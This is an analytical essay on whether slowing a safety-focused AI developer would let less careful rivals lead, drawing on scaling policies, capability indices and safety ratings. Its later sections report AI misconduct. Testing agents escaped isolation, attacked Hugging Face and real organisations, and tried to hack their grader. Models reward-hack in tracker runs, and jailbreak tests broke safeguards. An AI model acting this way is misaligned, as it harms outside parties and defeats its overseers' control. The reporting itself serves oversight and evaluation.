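# Whether slowing a safety-focused AI developer would hand the frontier to less careful rivals

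## The claim and the premises it rests on

A handful of companies build the general-purpose AI models at the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached. Several of these companies have warned for years that such models could one day cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, yet they keep building them. One reason they give is that if a careful company held back, the technology would still advance, and rivals who take fewer precautions would move ahead and leave the world in more danger than before.

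This is a claim about what would happen, so evidence can count for or against it. Its best-known proponent is Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic is safety-focused in the sense that it says it takes more precautions than its rivals, and the claim depends partly on whether it does.

### The claim in Anthropic's policy

The introduction to Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the clearest published version of the claim. The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and this version took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now argued that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused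 to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the result could be a less safe world in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument was therefore a forecast, and Anthropic cited no past case to support it.

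The argument also assumes that a less careful developer would take the lead if the current leader paused. The lead would pass to whichever developer is next, which is not necessarily the one with the weakest protections. If there are several near-frontier developers (companies whose best model is within about six months of the frontier), the next one may be roughly as careful as the one that paused.

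An appendix to the policy turns the argument into rules. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic promises no delay in the large range of cases between these two, where rivals are close behind and their precautions are uncertain.

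Anthropic has since softened this a little, adding in April 2026 that it may pause in other circumstances. It called the change mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. It also keeps the original passage about the weakest protections, including the remark that the situation has not arisen.

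In the post announcing Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave somewhat different reasons for the rewrite: tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the policy's highest requirements by itself. These are mostly reasons to think that a lone developer cannot make its models safe enough. The stronger claim at issue here is that a lone developer would do harm if it stopped for that reason.

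### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version and, on the day of its release, argued for the stronger claim in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself and not for the company. He started from the old policy, which readers generally took to require that Anthropic, at higher levels of capability, protect its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing so much that it amounted to a pause.

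Such a pause might do some good if other developers did the same, but Karnofsky does not expect them to. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a one-sided pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". For that reason, he thinks today's industry does not fit the common picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all hold back but each fears being the only one to do so. Much of the argument depends on his claim about these companies, but he declined to name them, and readers have only his word for it.

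A pause might also alarm governments into acting, but Karnofsky objects that a company could be in what he calls the grey zone, where it can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped in that zone would look deluded to outsiders and would probably make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

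Some of his case has little to do with rivals. The old policy would have forced a very costly pause if the company found that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and he felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that it had not. That is a good argument against rules a company cannot meet, but it does not show that less careful developers would take the lead.

Karnofsky thinks pausing unilaterally could be right in various circumstances that may plausibly arise, and he keeps a private document describing them. He objects to promising such a pause in advance, because so much depends on the politics and evidence at the time. This is a much weaker claim than saying that restraint by a careful developer makes the world less safe.

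### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea is older than Anthropic's policy. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, asked why people who feared AI were working alongside AI companies instead of campaigning against them. Part of his answer was that the leading companies at the time at least took the danger seriously, and that slowing them might leave the lead to others who did not. Later that year the researcher Katja Grace answered the general case against slowing in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She objected that people had dismissed the option without working it through, and that joining a race is not obviously rational when the winner may be destroyed along with everyone else. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote a series on slowing AI in 2023, distinguished between slowing one lab, which changes the labs' relative positions, and slowing all of them, which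 can give people more time while leaving those positions roughly unchanged. The debate had tended to treat the two as the same.

The worry was also present when companies first adopted scaling policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea for these policies with Karnofsky in 2023. In a passage Karnofsky reproduces, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It proposed an escape clause under which a developer could continue if others' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them. The developer should then state openly that its own work was no longer safe.

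Version 3.0 contains a milder form of this clause. If Anthropic finds that the industry's models pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that competitors impose anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its capabilities and precautions compare with theirs. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. So Anthropic treats the comparison with rivals as something that needs evidence.

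### Five premises

Taken apart, the claim rests on five premises:

1. The constrained developer is more careful than the developers that would replace it.
2. The constraint costs it its position at or near the frontier.
3. Its rivals keep advancing without it.
4. Which developer leads affects how things turn out.
5. The harm from a change of leader exceeds the gain from extra time.

The argument needs all of these premises. If the rivals are just as careful, it makes little difference who is ahead. If the developer has a long lead, it can give up part of it and still be in front. If the rivals depend heavily on the leader's published ideas or its models' outputs, they will slow down when it does.

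Anthropic has provided some evidence that restraint makes it lose ground to rivals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a warning from the company's stock-market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But a company lists in a prospectus whatever might go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but not how much ground it would lose.

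The premise about harm and time is easy to overlook, and whether it holds depends on amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer leads and 14% if its rival does, and that a constraint lowers the careful developer's chance of leading from 100% to 50%. The loss of ground then adds two percentage points of expected risk. If the extra time for safety work removes three points, the constraint reduces risk overall, even though the careful developer was safer than its rival and lost ground to it. Someone who defends the claim therefore has to say how much safer the careful developer is and how little the extra time would reduce the risk. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Karnofsky's essay gives a number for either.

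### How developers make a model, and what a constraint can stop

Whether the premises hold depends on what kind of slowing is meant, and knowing how a frontier model is built helps to distinguish the kinds. Developers start with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. It takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning computing hardware and the time to run it. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks where success earns a reward, and tests it for dangerous abilities.

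Staff can start using the model at this point, before customers have access, to write code, run experiments and help prepare the next model. The model can therefore be very useful to its developer even if it never goes on sale. When they release a model, most US frontier developers let customers use it over the internet and keep the weights on servers they control, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run.

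A release delay keeps a finished model from the public while development continues inside the company. The developer loses revenue and perhaps customers, but it may lose little technical ground, since it can still use the model to build the next one. The delay also keeps the model's outputs away from rivals who might train on them.

A training pause has a broader effect because it delays the next model itself, but it need not halt all work. UA.News reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some, though by no means all, of the lost time.

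A compute cap, set by an authority or by the developer itself, limits how much hardware goes into training. The developer can still look for more efficient methods, but it stays at a disadvantage while the cap lasts, because a rival without one can keep adding hardware. The premise that a slowed developer loses its position looks strong here if the cap applies to only one company.

A waiting period is a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). The developer can still sell the model during this time, but it gives up two weeks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models that then do the same. If that process will decide the race between developers, the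 delay could matter more than its length suggests. If human researchers and hardware still limit the speed of progress, the disadvantage may be slight.

All four of these can be unilateral restraint, where one developer slows while the others remain free to continue. If a law binds every developer in a country, much of the domestic version of the claim no longer applies, because less careful domestic rivals have to slow too. The claim still applies to rivals abroad. Amodei was already asking for binding rules modeled on aviation regulation in June 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that he has since argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Someone can fully accept the claim about unilateral restraint and support such a law for that reason.

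### Amodei's turn towards pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now accepts some slowing himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He uses "pacing" to mean running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it.

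Amodei still wants other developers to slow down along with Anthropic. He proposed three steps, and the only one Anthropic took on alone was to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which does not in itself limit speed. Limits on the pace of progress would come through coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that slowing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The more that extra time would reduce the risk, the harder it is to argue that the harm from a change of leader would outweigh the benefit of slowing.

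In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the six-week delay and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The rival he named was now the authoritarian state that might build powerful AI first, instead of the careless company. He also denied that Anthropic's "race to the top", its name for pushing others to adopt better safety practices by example, means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

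In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Dario Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, his deciding reason for continuing must be his belief that AI can be built safely or the benefits he expects from it, rather than fear of rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if those talks fail and China seems determined to race.

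## What it means to lead the AI frontier

The claim that a careful developer must keep its lead does not specify what kind of lead. A company might sell the best model, or have a better one that only its staff use. It might own the most computing hardware, earn the most revenue, have AI do the largest share of its research, or have the most influence on rivals and lawmakers. A developer that slows down can lose one of these leads and keep the others.

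### What each lead is worth

Outsiders can see who has the best publicly released model. That model attracts customers and pushes rivals to release something better. A careful developer that lost this lead would lose sales and attention, but its research could continue much as before. Anthropic's warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace depends largely on public models, because rivals can see and respond to them.

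A developer's most capable model may not be available to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic offers one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to paying subscribers, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical work. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

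The developer with the best internal model learns about abilities like these first and has some time to help fix the flaws. If a careful developer lost this lead, a less careful one would get that time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, applies this argument to governments. If a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself. The argument only requires a developer to have the best model in one dangerous field, even if that model isn't on sale. Safety research requires even less, since a model close to the best will probably show most of the same problems.

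Compute determines how large a model a developer can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. Anthropic writes that most past gains in capability came simply from using more compute. A developer that pauses training still has its hardware and can start again, so it may fall behind in models for a while without losing its lead in compute. Anyone who argues that a slowed developer could never catch up therefore needs to explain how it would also lose compute.

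Revenue pays for hardware and staff, so the argument that safety work needs a commercially successful company depends on this lead. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, economist Jason Furman points out that people can switch easily between ChatGPT and Claude, whereas on Facebook they had to be where their friends were. A developer could lose customers quickly during a delay, but it might also win them back quickly with a better model. Investors may be harder to keep happy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

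A developer leads in automated research when its models do more of the work of building their successors than its rivals' models do. This requires a strong internal model and enough compute to run many copies of it. If a careless rival gained this lead and recursive self-improvement proved powerful, the lead might become permanent. This is probably the most alarming argument for staying ahead. For this argument, a lead in public models or revenue matters only to the extent that it pays for hardware.

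Influence depends less on rank. Amodei writes that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully than from the lead. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A company can have that kind of reputation without the top benchmark score. But Karnofsky's point that the leader is the most credible party to propose a draw requires a lead that rivals can see.

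### Who led in autumn 2026

The company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index and launched the current version on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic led at launch and again in mid-November, with a newer model. OpenAI came second at launch and again in mid-November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google had moved up to third by the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

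The leader differed on other measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader composite from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), reports that Astra's successor led GDPx, a set of 206 tasks. The tasks come from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, which the team chose because it expects frontier models to matter most there. Google led on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

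| Measure | Date in 2026 | Leader | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62; Gemini 4 Neon (Google), 61 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | After GPT-6 Astra's release in September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 |
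| GDPx | 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | |
| Arena, overall votes | 23–29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), eighth at 1502 |
| Arena, front-end coding votes | 23–29 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1822 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1820, a statistical tie |
| Computing power of chips produced | Forecast for the year, cited in May | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei (China), 4% of Nvidia's total |

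In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led at least one ranking. The chip figures compare manufacturers in two countries, so they don't show which American developer has the most compute.

### How a capability index works

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. FrontierCode, a private set of 132 coding tasks, counts for 15% of the total, so a model that solves nine more of them gains about one point on the index. The top two models were one point apart on 27 October. Artificial Analysis also found that six models led at least one of the nine tests, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot and one from Meta.

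The choice of tests can change which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests and dropped a science test that the best models had nearly solved. After a larger revision in October, GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1. That revision also widened the gap between the leader and the best model classed as open-weight from 3 points to 12.

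A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, though the lowest setting cost about a tenth as much per task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 63%, while Hindustan Times reported 68.1%, probably because the testers used different tools or settings. That difference is larger than many gaps between leading models.

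The ECI uses a statistical model instead of fixed weights. Epoch AI draws on 41 benchmarks, and no model has to take them all. If two benchmarks have some models in common, their scores show which benchmark is harder, and Epoch can then place every model and benchmark on one scale. Epoch AI describes the link between capability and score as a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which in its simplest form is:

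expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.1, a model rated 164 should score about 60% and one rated 166 about 65%. If the difficulty were 130, both would score about 97%, so the benchmark would barely distinguish them. Hard benchmarks are therefore more useful for comparing the strongest models.

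Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out about fourteen months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025. At that pace, GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead equals about six weeks of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can handle. If that still held, a two-point lead would mean handling tasks about a third longer.

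Even those estimates may be too precise. Epoch fits all the scores together, so a model's rating can shift when other models' results are added. A model also needs only four benchmark results to get a rating. Epoch runs some tests itself, but other results come from developers' own reports, which may be selective. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But a logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score has to be lowered slightly, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that this adjustment affects the results.

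*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on the statistical model behind the index. A high rating also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

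A composite index can still distinguish a leading developer from one far behind, but a gap of one or two points is poor evidence that a careful developer has lost anything important.

### A secret leader and an influential follower

A lab could have the strongest model in the world and release nothing. It would fall behind in public rankings as its rivals released new models, but it would still hold the frontier. As with any release delay, it would give up revenue but could keep working with the model. Its rivals and the government would have little reason to believe it was ahead, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it was careful.

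Anthropic moved some way in this direction in late November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reports. If Anthropic now falls in the public indices, that alone will not show that its internal models are worse than its rivals'. Anthropic's own measurements would not settle the question for outsiders either. According to online notes headed *Epoch AI*, it keeps a private version of the ECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The delay to pretraining is more likely than the release pause to reduce Anthropic's actual capabilities.

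Now suppose a second lab ranks third on benchmarks, but every other developer copies its safety methods. It may sell less and learn of new dangers later than the leaders do, but it may also do more to make the whole industry safer than a leader nobody imitates. It still needs models strong enough to test whether its methods work at the frontier, but third place can be close enough for that. On 18 November, the third-ranked model was four points behind the first. A lab can therefore lose first place and remain influential, though this example doesn't show how far it could fall before others stopped copying it.

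The second lab would still have no control over what the leader did. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, good practice everywhere else might not be enough. Someone who favors staying ahead could fairly object to the example for that reason, but would then need to explain how a careful lab in first place could stop the careless one.

### Whether the race has a finish line

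How much a few months matter depends on whether a small lead can become permanent. Furman thinks there is no finish line and so no such thing as winning. He expects a shrinking part of the economy to need the best model, and he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares about the difference between 400 and 500 miles an hour, but most people would never notice it. He also thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge from spreading, so a leader can protect at most a small edge.

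Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where success depends on how a system compares with a rival's and the second best may not work. On his view, a careful developer that fell a few months behind would lose some sales and perhaps its early warning of new cyber capabilities. The effect on the wider economy would be small, since the benefits there depend much more on how people use the technology.

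Anthropic also says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but it believes a lead can last. It argues that more compute lets a developer run more experiments and so find better methods, and that AI models that do research will speed up this process. In its words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which then becomes a durable lead. Anthropic makes this argument about countries, but the same reasoning could apply to companies.

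An example with invented figures illustrates when a small lead would become decisive. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose AI speeds up research so much that the first doubling takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks and the fourth three weeks. After about eleven months, the leader is nearly five times as capable as the follower, though the follower is still only three months behind. A 14-day waiting period would take up a small part of the first doubling but two-thirds of the fourth.

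The second case depends on two strong assumptions. Each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even as research gets harder and hardware runs short, and the follower must be unable to copy what the leader learns. Furman disputes the second assumption. The close scores in November fit his view better, but they do not rule out the second case, because an index of released models cannot measure how fast research is speeding up inside a company.

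If Furman is right, a careful developer can fall a few months behind and recover, whatever stage the technology has reached. If leads compound, a pause would set a developer back least before AI starts to speed up AI research and most afterward, which is also when the developer would have the strongest safety reasons to stop.

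## Whether the rivals are less careful

When one developer slows down, the effect on safety depends on who takes its place. In November 2026, OpenAI and Google ranked right behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index. The case against slowing Anthropic is therefore strong only if those two, or whoever might pass them, take clearly fewer precautions than Anthropic does.

A company's practices are better evidence of care than its statements about how much it worries. A careful developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before its own staff rely on it, and again before release. It protects the weights from theft and builds safeguards that still work when users try to get around them. It publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets outside evaluators check them. It stops if it can't show that a model is safe enough. Outsiders can observe some of these practices fairly well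 and others hardly at all.

### What the ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a voluntary survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

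Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed at 1.32, so the gap between third and fourth was slightly larger than that between first and third. The other five companies scored below 1.

The top companies scored nearly the same on existential safety, the area that matters most to the argument about catastrophe. The institute uses the term to mean readiness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. Reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy, and that they scored higher than the others mainly because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers.

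SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, did a narrower study of the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Anthropic was also the only company to document anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. But the study appeared two months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce risk regardless of what others did, so its lead may have shrunk since.

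Both ratings depend heavily on documents. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging its quality, and they warn that companies may not follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence but could not verify what companies said about themselves. It did not grade the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose how they protect them.

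Companies also lose marks directly for being secretive. Ten of the institute's indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not answer it. This penalty probably doesn't explain the order at the top, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still rank in that order on the published grades if the information-sharing grades are left out. But it could well exaggerate the gap between those four and everyone else, because a reviewer with nothing to read is likely to give an F.

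One area, current harms, is graded more on how models perform and what has gone wrong. Anthropic got a B- in it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C-. Meta got a D-, lower than both Chinese companies.

Anthropic does not stand out when companies are rated on disclosure alone. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers scored how much companies reveal about matters such as training data and compute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked in the middle, while xAI scored 14 out of 100.

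### Tests of the models themselves

Two newer projects run the same tests on different companies' models, so a company gets no credit for a well-written policy. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a July attempt to break the misuse safeguards of four leading models. FAR.AI automatically combined known tricks into a vast range of attacks. It counted a model as broken when a single attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

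FAR.AI found no such attack on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It broke Google's model for less than $300 and xAI's for $58. These figures apply to FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might do better. Anthropic and OpenAI had made misuse harder but not impossible. In a test that spring, US government investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

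In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a wider set of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a measure of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Reward hacking bears on loss of control because an agent that cheats on ordinary work may be hard to trust with more important work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

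| Developer | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | Estimated cost of breaking misuse safeguards, July 2026 (FAR.AI) | Runs in which the model cheated, December 2026 (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Over $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Over $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Under $300 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Not tested | |
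| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not tested | Among the worst |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Not tested | |
| xAI | F (0.65) | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not tested | |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not tested | |

Cheating rates can differ widely between one company's models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more often than xAI's Grok 4.7, while the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%. A company's standing can therefore change within months, and a single bad result may reflect the product more than the company.

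Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the field because AI labs pay it for private evaluations. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest.

### The incidents of 2026

The institute's grades use evidence only up to June, so they don't reflect what happened in July. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery that its own agents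 were probably responsible to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July and a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

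Amodei calls the cases outside OpenAI less severe. He runs one of the companies involved, but OpenAI's case does look worse by the numbers, which fits the usual ranking, with Anthropic a little ahead. Still, both companies failed at the basic task of keeping a dangerous test from reaching the outside world. In both cases the harm came from the testing that is supposed to show a model is safe, so testing a lot isn't enough to make a company careful.

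The incidents do little to help rank the other developers. A company that runs few tests of this kind, or doesn't look closely at what its agents do, will have fewer incidents to report. It may also find an incident and not disclose it. Counting reported incidents could therefore make Anthropic look worse than a rival that discloses less. A fair comparison would require knowing how many such tests each company ran and who examined the logs, and no outside body collects that information for all of them.

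The cases against Google and Meta are different. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute pointed to lawsuits against Google over Character.ai, a chatbot company, alleging that its chatbot contributed to deaths and self-harm. OpenAI faces a similar lawsuit. The reviewers also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Such cases can show how a company responds to mounting evidence of harm, but a company that protects its young users badly might still be good at containing a dangerous model, and the reverse is just as possible.

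### The likely replacements in the United States

OpenAI would be the most likely company to replace Anthropic, and it is also the closest to Anthropic in care. In the institute's index, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and worked with more outside testers. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time.

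OpenAI looks weaker on governance, where the institute gave it a C and Anthropic a B. Its leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. It has also disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only after many of its staff had been using it for some time. That is a serious gap if the main danger comes from what models do inside the company. But OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so it is unclear whether Anthropic or Google does better.

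Both companies have promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully delivered it, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. He finds the risk reports from both companies, and sometimes from Google, quite revealing, but thinks any of the three companies could game such a report. He notes that Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* alongside a framework it wrote to satisfy California's law on frontier AI.

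Google DeepMind does a little worse. Reviewers could not tell who inside the company has the authority to stop a release, and found no formal audit. In July, its misuse safeguards were far weaker than OpenAI's. They may have improved, since Gray Swan broke Gemini 4 Neon's chemical-weapons safeguards on 5.7% of attempts in its December results, against 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's reviewers did credit Google with a sound plan for matching the security of its weights to the danger of its models, but only people inside the company know how well it has carried out that plan. Anthropic can hardly claim a large advantage here, since Karnofsky admitted that the company saw no plausible way to build the strongest defences in time without something close to a pause.

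The difference is larger with Meta, though the evidence is thinner. Meta publishes a safety framework, and reviewers praised its analysis of how a model might cause harm. But they judged its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and found that Meta's board has no power over releases. Meta has a whistleblowing policy, but it has enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

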